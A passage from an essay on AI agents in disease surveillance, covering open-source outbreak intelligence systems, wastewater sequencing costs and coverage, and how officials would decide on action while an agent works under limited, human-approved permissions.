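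These investigations are the best argument for using AI agents in disease surveillance. Each finding determines where to look next, which may be a laboratory's inventory, a hospital's records, a vaccine database or a foreign newspaper. An agent could follow a lead to a source that the designers of a fixed workflow hadn't thought to include.

Narrower systems already collect some of this material. The World Health Organization's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system gathers news articles and other public reports worldwide, and human analysts decide which may point to an outbreak. Britain's Biothreats Radar combines open sources with data from across government. Fourteen departments and agencies use it, and the government relied on it during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. An agent could compare a strange sequence with all these reports much faster than a small team.

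Most investigations like the ones above could probably fit into a few hours of work, followed by a wait for new samples or test results. A harness could store the evidence and start a fresh run each time they arrived, so the AI system would not need to pursue one goal for months. Surveillance must continue for years, but each week's sample goes through the same steps, and ordinary statistics can compare it with stored results from earlier weeks.

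The agent could also work with limited permissions. It would need to read sensitive records, which raises privacy concerns, but it would not need permission to contact the public or close an airport. It could draft a request for another PCR test for a scientist to approve. A false alarm that reached the public directly could cause panic and make officials slower to believe the next alarm.

### Money, sampling sites and decisions

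Better investigation cannot help where nobody has taken a sample. The 27 CASPER sites in the published data cover about 4% of the US population. At the observatory's 2024 estimate of $22,000 for 25 billion read pairs, weekly samples from ten times as many sites would cost about $12 million a year for sequencing alone. A government could easily afford that, but philanthropic donors pay for much of the current network. Treatment plants also have to agree to take part, and laboratories need staff to process the samples every week, even in years when no new pathogen appears.

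*Nucleic Acid Observatory Updates, April 2025* (2025) describes a grant that provides $3.03 million for wastewater sequencing and reserves $50,000 for a rapid response to something seriously concerning. The reserve could pay for more tests, but public health agencies would need to take over in a real outbreak.

Officials would then have to decide how much evidence justifies action. If CASPER found an engineered virus in two cities, with no known patients, waiting a week for more samples would make a false alarm less likely, but with a three-day doubling time, infections would grow fivefold. An AI system could estimate the probabilities and lay out the options. It could not settle how much disruption a society should accept in response to a 10% chance of a pandemic, and it would have no authority to impose an answer.

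Responding also takes people and equipment in the right places, as two outbreaks in 2026 showed. After hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in the South Atlantic, Britain sent a mobile laboratory to Saint Helena and dropped military medics and supplies by parachute onto Tristan da Cunha. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola on 17 May, and in June Britain was still committing money to develop treatments and rapid tests for it.
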